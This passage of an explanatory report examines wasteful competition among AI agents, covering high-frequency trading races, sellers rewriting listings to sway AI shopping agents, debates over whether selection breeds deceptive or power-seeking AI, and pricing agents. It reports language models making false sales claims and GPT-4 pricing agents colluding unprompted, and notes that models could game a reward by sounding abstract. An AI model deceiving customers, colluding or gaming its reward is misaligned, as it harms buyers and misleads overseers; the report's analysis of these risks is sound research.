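Behaviour that looks useless can also help agents learn something else. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents to gather 24 kinds of berry worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when every berry the agent ate became worth only 1 point. This delay made the cause so hard to identify that agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison.

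In a second version, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others. Any agent could then punish it, in which case the offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. If an agent punished one that had broken no rule, the punisher lost 20 points and the victim lost 35. A third version added a pointless rule against eating one of the harmless berries, with the same penalty.

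Enforcing the pointless rule resembles a wasteful positional trait because each punishment earned the punisher 15 points but left the group 20 points worse off, and the rule protected nobody. Yet groups with both rules learned to avoid the poison better than groups with only the useful one. Later in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. They were also less likely to go back to punishing innocent agents.

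The extra rule probably helped because agents had to learn to recognise an offender, approach it and aim, and the rule gave them more practice. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already found another possible benefit of pointless rules that impose little burden, using a simpler model. Such rules made groups less likely to collapse when members wrongly came to doubt that others would enforce the rules.

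In the berry experiment, groups with the pointless rule learned better and had significantly higher total earnings in the third and fourth tenths of training. They no longer earned significantly more by the end, possibly because enforcing the extra rule offset the benefit. The designers supplied both rules, so the result doesn't show that agents would invent such useful practice themselves.

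## AI agents competing in shared markets

The agents in the berry experiment influenced one another because researchers put them in the same simulation. Two banks' trading programs may never train together, but each can still affect how the other develops once both are in use. When a program loses money, its developers adjust or replace it. When a shopping assistant recommends poor products, customers move to another. A company can try several sets of instructions for its sales agent and keep the one that sells most. In each case, people keep or drop versions based on results that depend partly on what rivals do.

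Selection doesn't reward spite if each bank adjusts its program to raise its own profit. It can reward spite if investors move their money to the highest-ranked fund, because they are then selecting on relative performance, but the reward is small when there are many funds.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on competing agents. But stock exchanges record when each order arrives, so economists have been able to measure high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Engineers wrote the rules that many of these programs follow, so high-frequency trading is a precedent for competition between learning agents rather than an example of it.

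### The race to trade on stale prices

A fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trades near New York, while futures contracts on the same index trade in Chicago. When the price in Chicago jumps, offers in New York are out of date for a few thousandths of a second. A trader who has offered to sell the fund at the old price tries to cancel the offer, and others try to accept it first. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest trader gets the whole profit. This resembles an all-pay auction in which traders bid with speed.

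*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) models how much traders spend on speed. Suppose stale prices are worth 100 a day to whoever is fastest, and the equipment needed to compete costs each firm 10 a day. Ten firms then enter. One posts offers, the other nine try to trade on them when they go stale, and each firm wins a tenth of the races. The nine each earn 10, which just covers their equipment. The firm that posts offers loses 90 to the others and pays 10 for equipment, and it recovers this 100 by giving ordinary investors slightly worse prices. Together the ten firms spend the full 100 on equipment, so dissipation is 100%, and investors pay for all of it.

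The profit available from trading on stale prices doesn't shrink when firms buy faster equipment. If ten equally fast firms all halve their reaction times, prices go stale just as often and each firm still wins a tenth of the races. Data from Chicago and New York are consistent with this. Between 2005 and 2011, the median time for which traders could exploit a price gap between the two markets fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between the cities from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

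Ordinary trading records show only who won. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages for 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022) gives these results:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common length of a race | 5–10 millionths of a second |
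| Share of trading volume that takes place in races | About 20% |
| Share of wins and losses that belong to the top six firms | Over 80% |
| Value of an average race | About half of the smallest possible price step |
| Cost to investors | About 0.005% of the value traded |

That cost is 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. Applied to stock markets worldwide, their figures imply about $5 billion a year is at stake.

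The $5 billion is the amount firms compete for, and they may spend less than that to win it. The two amounts are equal in the 2015 model because new firms can always enter, but six firms dominated the London races and may keep some of the money as profit. Exchanges receive another part by selling fast connections and data. These payments only move money between companies, so the waste is in the cables, computers and engineers' time.

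Weather provides separate evidence that speed advantages harm investors. Rain and snow disrupt the microwave links between Chicago and New York, temporarily removing the fastest traders' lead. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell during these disruptions.

Automated trading as a whole isn't wasteful. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research finding that automated trading made markets more liquid and prices more informative on average. Replacing a slower, more expensive human trader with a computer can lower costs for everyone, but a connection a few microseconds faster than a rival's mostly changes who wins.

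### Trading firms that invest in computing power

Trading firms also compete to find patterns in market data that predict prices. More computing power helps a firm find patterns that others have missed, but once rivals find them too, their trades move prices and the profit disappears.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, models this as an arms race. ("Epiplexity" is structure in data that a learner with limited computing power can discover.) Each of *N* firms chooses an effort γᵢ, which is how fast it expands its computing power. Its payoff is

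R(γᵢ − γ̄) − c(γᵢ) − δ(γ̄)·S

Here γ̄ is the average effort of all firms. R is the benefit of being ahead of that average, and c is the cost of the firm's own effort. S is the stock of patterns that only this firm knows, and δ is how much value each pattern loses as the whole industry's computing power grows.

If a firm raises its effort by one unit, the average rises by 1/N, so its lead grows by only 1 − 1/N. The higher average also speeds up the loss of its own patterns. In equilibrium, the benefit of the last unit of effort, less that loss, equals its cost:

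R′(0)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ\*)·S/N = c′(γ\*)

For example, let two firms each start with 100. Each gains 10 for every unit by which its effort exceeds the average and loses 10 for every unit by which it falls short. Effort costs half its square, and each unit of average effort destroys 2 of every firm's existing profit. The equation then gives 5 − 1 = γ\*, so each firm chooses an effort of 4. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first:

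| | B's effort is 0 | B's effort is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's effort is 0 | 100, 100 | 76, 108 |
| A's effort is 4 | 108, 76 | 84, 84 |

A firm gains 8 by making the effort whatever its rival does, but when both make it, each ends up with 84 instead of 100. Half of each firm's loss is the cost of computing, and the other half comes from its patterns disappearing faster. With ten firms under the same rules, effort rises to 8.8 and each firm keeps only about 44, because each bears less of the damage its own effort does.

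The model assumes most of what makes the race wasteful: firms benefit from their relative position, industry-wide effort destroys existing profits, the firms are identical, and effort discovers nothing of wider value. From these assumptions, Noguer i Alonso derives an equation for how much effort firms make and shows that they all choose the same effort, nobody's rank changes, and everyone earns less than if they had agreed to stop. Noguer i Alonso acknowledges that the best level of effort would no longer be zero if effort revealed something useful to society.

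Noguer i Alonso suggests that machine learning has raised spending on computing and data without increasing the total excess returns of informed investors. That would fit the model, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test the claim.

Firms can also waste effort by crowding onto the same pattern. In one of the paper's examples, traders choose between two patterns, and each pattern pays less as more traders use it. The better pattern is worth 4 to a lone trader and the other is worth 1, and a pattern's value is divided by 1 + 4x when a share *x* of traders uses it. In equilibrium, 95% of traders choose the better pattern, though total profit would be highest at 75%. This loses only about 5% of the possible profit, so even severe crowding need not be very wasteful. AI agents built on the same language models could crowd more than people do because they would tend to find the same patterns.

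Meng and Chen model how fast patterns lose their value as more investors use AI. The half-life of a pattern, or the time it takes to lose half its profit, is

ln 2/(θ + δ)

θ is the natural rate of decline and δ is the extra decline that AI trading causes. They set θ at 1.2% a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using AI, their model gives 18 months, which means that AI trading adds about 2.7% a month.

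The paper's definition of a "Red Queen equilibrium" includes the condition that the firm only just willing to adopt AI gains nothing from it after costs, so this is not a discovery about markets. The paper also states that AI-using firms as a group gain nothing, but this doesn't follow from the definition alone, because firms with lower costs could still profit. The proof that such an equilibrium exists requires managers to worry enough about differing from other managers. The section called empirical validation uses simulations calibrated to real data, so it can't show that firms' AI investments have actually cancelled each other out.

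### Sellers that rewrite listings for AI buyers

Shopping agents create a different race, because sellers can adapt to the preferences of the AI model that does the buying. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated online shop. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, with details from real Amazon listings. The buyers were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

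A buyer first made 200 choices, with the products in a different random order each time. The researchers then picked one product and gave a second AI model that product's features and every product's market share. They asked this model to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buyer, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The buyer then repeated the 200 choices with the products in the same positions as before.

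| Buyer | Average gain in market share (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 23.6 (phone cover) |

In 18 of the 24 combinations of buyer and product, the change wasn't statistically significant. So a seller who rewrites a listing has about a one in four chance of a clear gain, which may be large.

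Only one seller rewrote its listing in each test, and only once, so the results show a private gain when rivals do nothing but don't show what happens when they respond. If all eight sellers rewrote their listings, their average gain in market share would have to be zero. Allouah and colleagues note that the effects could be larger or smaller if several sellers did this at once.

Rewriting could still help buyers if it made the descriptions clearer. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the buyers were told to choose something suitable for a typical person, which gives no standard for judging their choices. Rewriting a description once with a language model is also very cheap, but the expense could become serious if sellers had to keep doing it. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model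 went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top. A seller who had tuned a listing for the preview might have had to rewrite it.

### When the first offer wins

AI buyers can also reward speed. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which customers' agents message businesses' agents and choose among their offers. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. The researchers put the advantage of responding quickly over offering better quality at 10 to 30 times.

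Suppose one restaurant's agent offers a meal for $20 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $15 after three seconds. If the customer's agent accepts whichever offer arrives first, the second restaurant gains nothing by lowering its price, but it could win by answering in half a second. The first restaurant would then have to speed up too. Saving two seconds is worth almost nothing to someone who will wait half an hour for the food.

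Competition between AI agents to answer faster resembles the race between high-frequency traders, but the waste might come from worse offers rather than higher spending. A business could speed up its agent's answers by using a smaller language model or having the agent reason less, both of which are cheaper.

The position bias that Allouah and colleagues measured differs from first-offer bias because their buyers saw all eight products at once, so no seller could win by acting sooner. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A platform that controls the order of products could therefore charge sellers a lot for a good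 position, though the fee would be a transfer from the seller to the platform.

Both studies used simulated markets. They show what sellers could gain by exploiting AI buyers, but not how much real sellers spend on doing so or whether their efforts cancel out.

### Price cuts and useful rivalry

Competition can leave all sellers worse off without being wasteful, if their customers gain. Suppose two sellers each have 50 customers who each pay 10. If both sellers cut their price to 8 and keep the same customers, together they lose 200 and the customers save 200. If each seller instead spends 100 on rewriting listings or answering faster, the sellers also lose 200, but the customers gain only if the changes are useful to them. The shared-loss test therefore has to include customers as well as competitors.

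The AI buyers in the simulated shop rewarded lower prices and higher ratings. Cutting the price of a product with a small market share by 1% raised its sales by about 1.6 to 2.2%, which Allouah and colleagues say is similar to estimates for human shoppers. A rise of 0.1 in a product's average rating increased its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%. But when the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time.

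Using their model of the buyers' choices, it can be roughly estimated that a new description for a product with an eighth of the market has, on average, about the same effect on Gemini's choices as a 16% price cut. The seller would probably prefer to change the description, since a price cut reduces its income from every sale. Buyers that are easy to influence with wording therefore weaken the pressure on sellers to lower prices.

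### Whether markets breed AI or let it run wild

Some researchers expect market competition to have much worse effects than waste. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will shape AI much as evolution shaped animals. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some differences lead to more offspring. AI systems seem to meet these conditions, because companies build many versions, copy features of the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the agents that best help them beat their rivals, and predicts that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

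In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. An animal is domesticated if people control its breeding, and people have bred most dogs to be gentle and obedient. AI is domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, and they have reasons to get rid of selfish or deceitful ones. Developers also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large steps, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents.

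Competition can even make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of Pan Am, whose security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulation and better engineering also made flying safer, so we can't conclude from the airline industry that customers' choices are enough on their own.

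Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be unsafe, because an army could select for aggression, as breeders of fighting dogs do. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed for resources without human control.

In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, but they think AI is moving towards the second. They point out that anyone can copy and alter a published model, and that markets may reward releasing a product quickly over making it safe. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan and produced a wide variety. In Boudry's view, if users choose addictive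 AI, the harm comes from human choices, as it does with cigarettes.

Müller and colleagues responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong. People can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry and Friederich had already accepted that AI is hard to understand, but noted that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for centuries without knowing about genes. However, farmers also had accidents, such as breeding potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

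This dispute is mainly about whether AI will become selfish and seek power. Human control offers less protection against wasteful positional traits, because people often choose them deliberately. Because judges and buyers liked the look, breeders have produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. Trading firms knowingly pay for faster connections, and each has a good reason to do so. Selection can also go wrong when people can't see the trait, as when language models learned from customers' choices to make false sales claims.

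#### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) examine what happens when buyers can observe almost exactly what an AI system does. In their model, machines run by AI make both consumer goods and new machines with the same software. Suppose each machine makes 3 units of output before it wears out. An ideal machine makes 1 replacement and 2 units of consumer goods, while a slightly faulty one makes 1.01 machines and 1.99 units of goods. If nothing stops the faulty software from spreading, the ratio of faulty to ideal machines grows to about 2.7 times its starting value after 100 generations.

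Prices can stop wasteful traits from spreading if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. Machines with these traits then become cheaper, so firms use them less in production. They reproduce more slowly than efficient machines and eventually disappear, so the efficient economy is stable.

This protection fails unless buyers have perfect knowledge. Buyers in the model see only an imprecise measure of each machine's performance, and smaller faults are harder to detect. As a fault shrinks, its reproductive advantage shrinks in proportion, but the effect of prices shrinks much faster. For example, if the advantage equals the size of the fault and the price effect equals 50 times its square, a fault of 0.1 has an advantage of 0.1 against a price effect of 0.5, so it dies out. A fault of 0.01 has an advantage of 0.01 against a price effect of only 0.005, so it spreads. More accurate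 monitoring might raise the 50 to 500, but a fault of 0.001 would still spread.

After one small fault has spread, another can spread on top of it. Ely and Szentes prove that in their model's only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. No firm in the model wants this outcome, and the machines don't need to be selfish in any ordinary sense for it to occur.

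The result depends on the software having some control over how much the economy copies it. Today, AI companies decide which models to copy and release. Market prices are also the only thing in the economic model that could stop the faulty machines. In practice, people would presumably notice consumer goods becoming scarcer, and governments could inspect or ban the machines. The smallest faults would also spread most slowly, leaving more time to act, but the proof doesn't establish how long the decline would take.

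## Ways to reduce the waste and what they cost

A remedy for one cause of waste may do nothing about another. For example, in the two-player Tullock contest for a prize of 100, selecting agents on their own scores instead of comparing the players in each match cuts each agent's spending from 50 to 25. This method can't cut spending further, because an agent earns the most by spending 25 when its opponent also spends 25.

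Macé and colleagues propose selecting agents by their absolute scores to avoid spite. This makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where an agent can gain only what its rival loses, so they also suggest replacing such games with tasks that need the same abilities. They make an exception for safety methods that rely on opposed agents, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

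They also suggest rewarding agents partly for benefiting others. If each agent in the Tullock contest receives *w* points for every point its rival earns, each spends 25(1 − *w*). With *w* at 0.5, both spend 12.5 and earn 37.5 instead of 25. But if only one agent has this reward, it spends 11 and earns 22, while its selfish rival spends 22 and earns 44. Macé and colleagues worry about a similar problem after training, when rivals might offer worse deals to an AI system they think is less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful a system is or may already have committed themselves.

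### Charging for the trait

Developers can also subtract a charge from an agent's reward. In the two-agent example from the start, the trait raises its holder's payoff by 3 whatever the rival does, so any charge above 3 makes dropping it the better choice. With a charge of 4, the rewards are as follows (A's first):

| | B lacks the trait | B has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| A lacks the trait | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
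| A has the trait | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

Both agents drop the trait, so each gets 10 and neither pays the charge. A charge of 2 would be too small, because an agent would still gain 1 from having the trait.

Charging agents only for the resources they use may not be enough. If the trait uses electricity worth 2 and the reward doesn't count it, an agent gains 5 from having the trait. Deducting the electricity from the reward lowers the gain to 3, so both agents still keep the trait. The total charge has to be more than 5 for them to drop it.

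A charge can also discourage useful effort. Suppose each agent can check its work, which raises its own earnings by 3 and takes nothing from its rival. If the developer charges 4 for the trait alone, each agent drops the trait, keeps checking and earns 13. But if checking uses as much computation as the trait, and the developer charges 4 for either, each agent drops both and earns 10. Without any charge, each would have kept both and earned 11.

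A price per token may do less damage because it reduces some kinds of effort more than others. When the price rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per token, the language model working alone in the earlier example only halves its reasoning and still gets 90% of the highest possible reward before token costs are subtracted. In a two-player Tullock contest for a prize of 100, the same increase cuts each agent's tokens from 25,000 to 2,500, and each still wins half the time.

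The closest experimental evidence is about deception rather than computation. In the experiment with AI prosecutors and jurors, a penalty for misleading tactics reduced their use, but the model also ended up much less persuasive than it did without the penalty.

### Rewarding what transfers

A developer could add an agent's score on a solo task to its reward. In the two-agent example, the trait lowers the solo score from 20 to 19 and adds 3 to the competitive score, so each solo point would have to count for more than 3 competitive points to discourage the trait. With a weight that large, it might be simpler to train on the solo task alone.

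Feng and colleagues avoid running other tasks during training by having GPT-4 score how general the model's reasoning looks. This adds only about $100 to a training run, partly because GPT-4 scores a sample of the games and the rest get the average score. However, the model could learn to raise its scores by sounding abstract without reasoning any better.

The size of the bonus also matters. Feng and colleagues got their best results on most tests when they multiplied the score for developing and adapting the reasoning by 0.2. A multiplier of 0.01 had little effect, and 0.3 made training unstable.

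### Wider opponent pools and solo tests

Training against a wider pool of opponents helps reduce cycling and narrow skills. In Core War, a longer history of opponents cut the number of cycles by 77%. But a wider pool wouldn't remove the trait in the two-agent example, because that trait helps against every opponent. A pool can also lack an opponent that would expose a remaining weakness. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo still lost 81% of its games to a new adversary when KataGo searched only 512 positions per move.

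A developer can test agents alone to decide when to stop training, without changing the training itself. The developer saves a copy of the agent at intervals and gives every copy the same solo tasks. If win rates against older copies keep rising while solo scores fall, the agent may be acquiring a trait with no outside use, and the developer can return to an earlier copy. Such tests can also reveal useful skills. In the experiment with simulated clams, those trained in groups still found distant food when alone.

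Small losses are hard to detect this way. If solo scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5, reliably distinguishing an average of 19 from 20 takes about 400 runs of each copy. A trait that only uses more electricity doesn't change the solo score, so the developer should record computation as well. If the developer repeatedly selects the copy that does best on the same few tasks, the agents will gradually adapt to those tasks.

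### Trading in batches

In financial markets, traders race to trade on stale prices because exchanges process orders one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange instead collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and carries out the trades at a single price.

Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them has an offer on the exchange that is now too cheap. In continuous trading, that firm has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling before another firm accepts the offer. In a batch auction, it only has to cancel before the interval ends. If it fails, the other nine must outbid one another for the shares, which pushes the price towards its new level. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the interval. If the interval is a tenth of a second,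 that happens one time in 20,000.

The batch interval must be long compared with the differences in speed between traders. *Libra* (2019) considers two traders who have equal chances if their orders fall in the same batch. With 2-millisecond batches, a trader who is 1 millisecond slower wins 25% of the time. The same formula gives 45% with 10-millisecond batches. But longer intervals let prices go stale (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026), so the best length is a compromise.

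Batching can also create a new cost. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, consider investors who know something the sellers don't. Suppose a seller has two shares, and each buy order is evidence that a share is worth 1 more, so a share is worth 1 if one order arrives and 2 if two arrive. The seller doesn't know how many will arrive, but would break even by asking 1 for the first share and 2 for the second. If the seller asks 1.5 for the first share instead, a single buyer pays 0.5 too much. Two buyers still pay 2 each, so the seller loses nothing in that case.

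Eibelshäuser and Smetak prove that some of this markup remains even when sellers compete perfectly. Batch auctions can therefore cost investors more than continuous trading when trading is busy and much of it comes from informed investors. To fix this, they propose letting traders make their offers depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction.

#### What exchanges have tried

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared 100 of its largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea before and after the switch:

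| Measure | Change after Taiwan ended batch auctions |
|---|---|
| Losses to faster or better-informed traders, for firms that post offers | +36.4% |
| What those firms keep to cover other costs and profit | −10.9% |
| Gap between the best buying and selling prices | +13.3% |
| Cost of trading immediately | +5.1% |

These results support the theory, but the benefit of batching was modest and uneven. In less-traded stocks, the changes in the first two rows cancelled out, and investors paid about the same as before. The switch also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, although Taiwan and South Korea responded to it in similar ways. Five seconds is about ten times the half-second that one study cited by Eibelshäuser and Smetak estimated to be best.

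Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and reports that continuous trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a commercial interest in the answer. Another academic study, cited by Eibelshäuser and Smetak, found that the gap was narrower under batch auctions, as Indriawan and colleagues did.

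In Europe, batch auctions run alongside continuous trading. They made up about 1.5% of trading on European venues in January 2019, and Cboe's *European Equities Q1 2026 Review* (2026) puts them at 7.9% of share trading in early 2026, up from 5.2% a year earlier. Cboe handles about four fifths of this auction trading, but the EU markets regulator ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) also finds that batch auctions have grown while continuous trading has declined. Traders may have moved for reasons other than avoiding speed races, since AFME's *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* notes that the recent growth coincided with new limits on "dark" trading, in which traders don't see prices in advance. As long as continuous trading remains available alongside the auctions, firms still have a reason to pay for speed.

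Major exchanges have not replaced continuous trading with batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). One reason may be that continuous trading earns them more. Exchanges charge fees on volume, and trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading. Many exchanges also sell the fast connections that the race for speed makes valuable.

### Selling priority instead of racing for it

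An exchange can keep the advantage of going first but auction it to a single firm. If ten firms race for an advantage worth 100, they might together spend 100 on equipment. In an auction, the winner pays up to 100 and the other nine pay nothing. The traders are no better off, but the exchange receives money that would otherwise have gone into cables and computers.

Arbitrum, a network for trading cryptocurrencies and related assets, introduced such an auction, called Timeboost. The winner pays the second-highest bid and gets a 200-millisecond head start over other traders for one minute. Before this, traders often sent many copies of the same order, hoping one would arrive first, and paid a fee for each copy that failed. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) compared Arbitrum with similar networks and found that duplicate orders fell and the platform's revenue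 rose. Traders without the head start failed more often when several wanted the same opportunity.

Unlike batching, selling priority leaves ordinary investors exposed to trades on stale prices. It also gives the platform a reason to keep those trades profitable, because the platform earns more when priority is worth more.

### Taxing positional spending

The economist Robert Frank makes a more general case for charging people who take part in positional races. In *Luxury Fever* (1999) and *The Darwin Economy* (2011), he argues that families spend heavily on things like houses partly to keep up with other families. For example, parents may stretch their budgets to live near a good school, but if they all do, house prices rise and the same number of children get places. Frank proposes a steeply progressive tax on household spending, calculated as income minus savings and a standard allowance.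 If everyone bought a slightly smaller house, nobody would lose rank, and the government could spend the revenue on something more useful.

In the earlier example, two trading firms each chose an effort of 4 and ended up with 84 instead of 100. A tax of 2 per unit of effort halves their effort. Each firm then keeps 90 and pays 4 in tax, so 6 of the original 100 is wasted instead of 16. A tax of 4 per unit reduces their effort to zero, so it raises no money.

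The main objection is that governments can't separate positional spending from the rest. A bigger house may impress the neighbours, but it also gives a family more room. Frank answers that officials needn't judge individual purchases if the highest rates apply only to very high total spending, most of which he thinks is positional. Critics can reply that the government would need to know whether he is right about that to set the rates.

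Speed in financial markets seems easier to target, and Capponi and Zhu cite a proposal to tax it. But a tax on all fast equipment could discourage some investments that help investors, because speed can also lower trading costs. Indriawan and colleagues cite research finding that these costs fell by 2% in Sweden when firms that post offers gained access to faster connections, and by 10% in Japan after an exchange upgraded its system.

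### Prizes, entrants and better tests

When agents use resources to impress a judge, the rules of the competition determine how much they waste. In the model by Frankel and Kartik, more prizes, fewer entrants or a more discriminating test reduce the share of the benefit that agents lose. Lower stakes reduce the amount they lose but not the share, and making the signal harder to produce changes neither.

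A smaller share doesn't always mean a smaller loss. Take three agents in a signalling tournament like the earlier ones, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ equal to 1:

| Prizes | Average total spent on signalling | Share of the prize money |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 67 | 67% |
| Two prizes of 100 | 83 | 42% |
| Two prizes of 50 | 42 | 42% |

Adding a second prize lowers the share but raises total spending, because there is more to win. Splitting the original prize lowers both. A shopping platform could similarly divide customers between the two best offers instead of sending everyone to the top one, although half the customers would then get the second-best offer.

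Limiting entry has a similar drawback. Cutting the number of agents from ten to two lowers the share wasted from 90% to 50%, but the average quality of the winner falls from 0.91 to 0.67. Making the test more discriminating avoids this loss. With ten agents, raising σ from 1 to 9 also cuts the waste to 50%, and the best agent still wins. For chatbots, this would mean giving more weight to correct solutions and less to length.

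Frankel and Kartik also note that waste can fall if agents of different quality choose the same signal, a case their formula excludes. A ranking that reported only broad grades might encourage this, since a model safely inside a grade would gain nothing from a slightly longer answer. But users would learn less about which model was better, and a model near a boundary could still gain a lot by competing.

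### Losing the harder opponents

Competing agents also get opponents that improve as they do, and reducing competition can remove this benefit. If agents in a Tullock contest value a rival's earnings as much as their own, they spend nothing, so they don't practice the skills the effort was meant to teach. In the experiments with text games, language models trained against a fixed opponent improved less at reasoning than models trained by self-play.

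Penalizing computation early in training could also discourage useful strategies. A new strategy often uses more resources before it starts to win, so an agent penalized for every step may abandon it too soon. A developer could wait to introduce the penalty until solo scores stop improving.

Ending a race early may also lose little. In hide-and-seek, agents from later stages were not consistently better than earlier ones at moving objects and building. Macé and colleagues think developers would need evidence that measures against spite don't make AI systems much less competitive, but that evidence doesn't yet exist for most of these remedies.

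### When restraint becomes collusion

Restraint that saves rivals money can hurt their customers. Suppose two sellers each choose how many units to offer. A unit costs 4 to make, and the price is 16 minus the total number on sale. The outcome depends on what each seller's reward includes:

| Reward | Price | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit plus the rival's | 10 | 36 |
| Own profit only | 8 | 32 |
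| Own profit minus the rival's | 4 | 0 |

Rewarding agents for a rival's success reduces waste in a Tullock contest, but when the agents are sellers, it leads them to charge the price a monopolist would. Selecting sellers by rank, which encourages spite, brings the price down to the cost of production. A developer therefore needs to know whether the competition benefits anyone outside it before choosing between these methods.

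Pricing algorithms can learn restraint even when each is rewarded only for its own profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple reinforcement learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, but they typically earned 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This response discourages price cuts. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long.

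Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that something similar can happen in practice. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations using it raised their margins over wholesale prices by 9% on average if they had competitors. Where two stations shared a local market, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. The results fit learned collusion but don't show how the software raised margins.

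Language models may need much less time to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than competing sellers normally would, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected the prices, and the agents' written plans suggested they were avoiding price wars.

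If sellers agree to stop racing to rewrite listings, they could easily agree to stop cutting prices too. It is safer for the platform to limit how often sellers can rewrite listings, just as an exchange can batch orders without needing traders to agree. The sellers' programs might still learn to keep prices high, so regulators would need to monitor prices as well.
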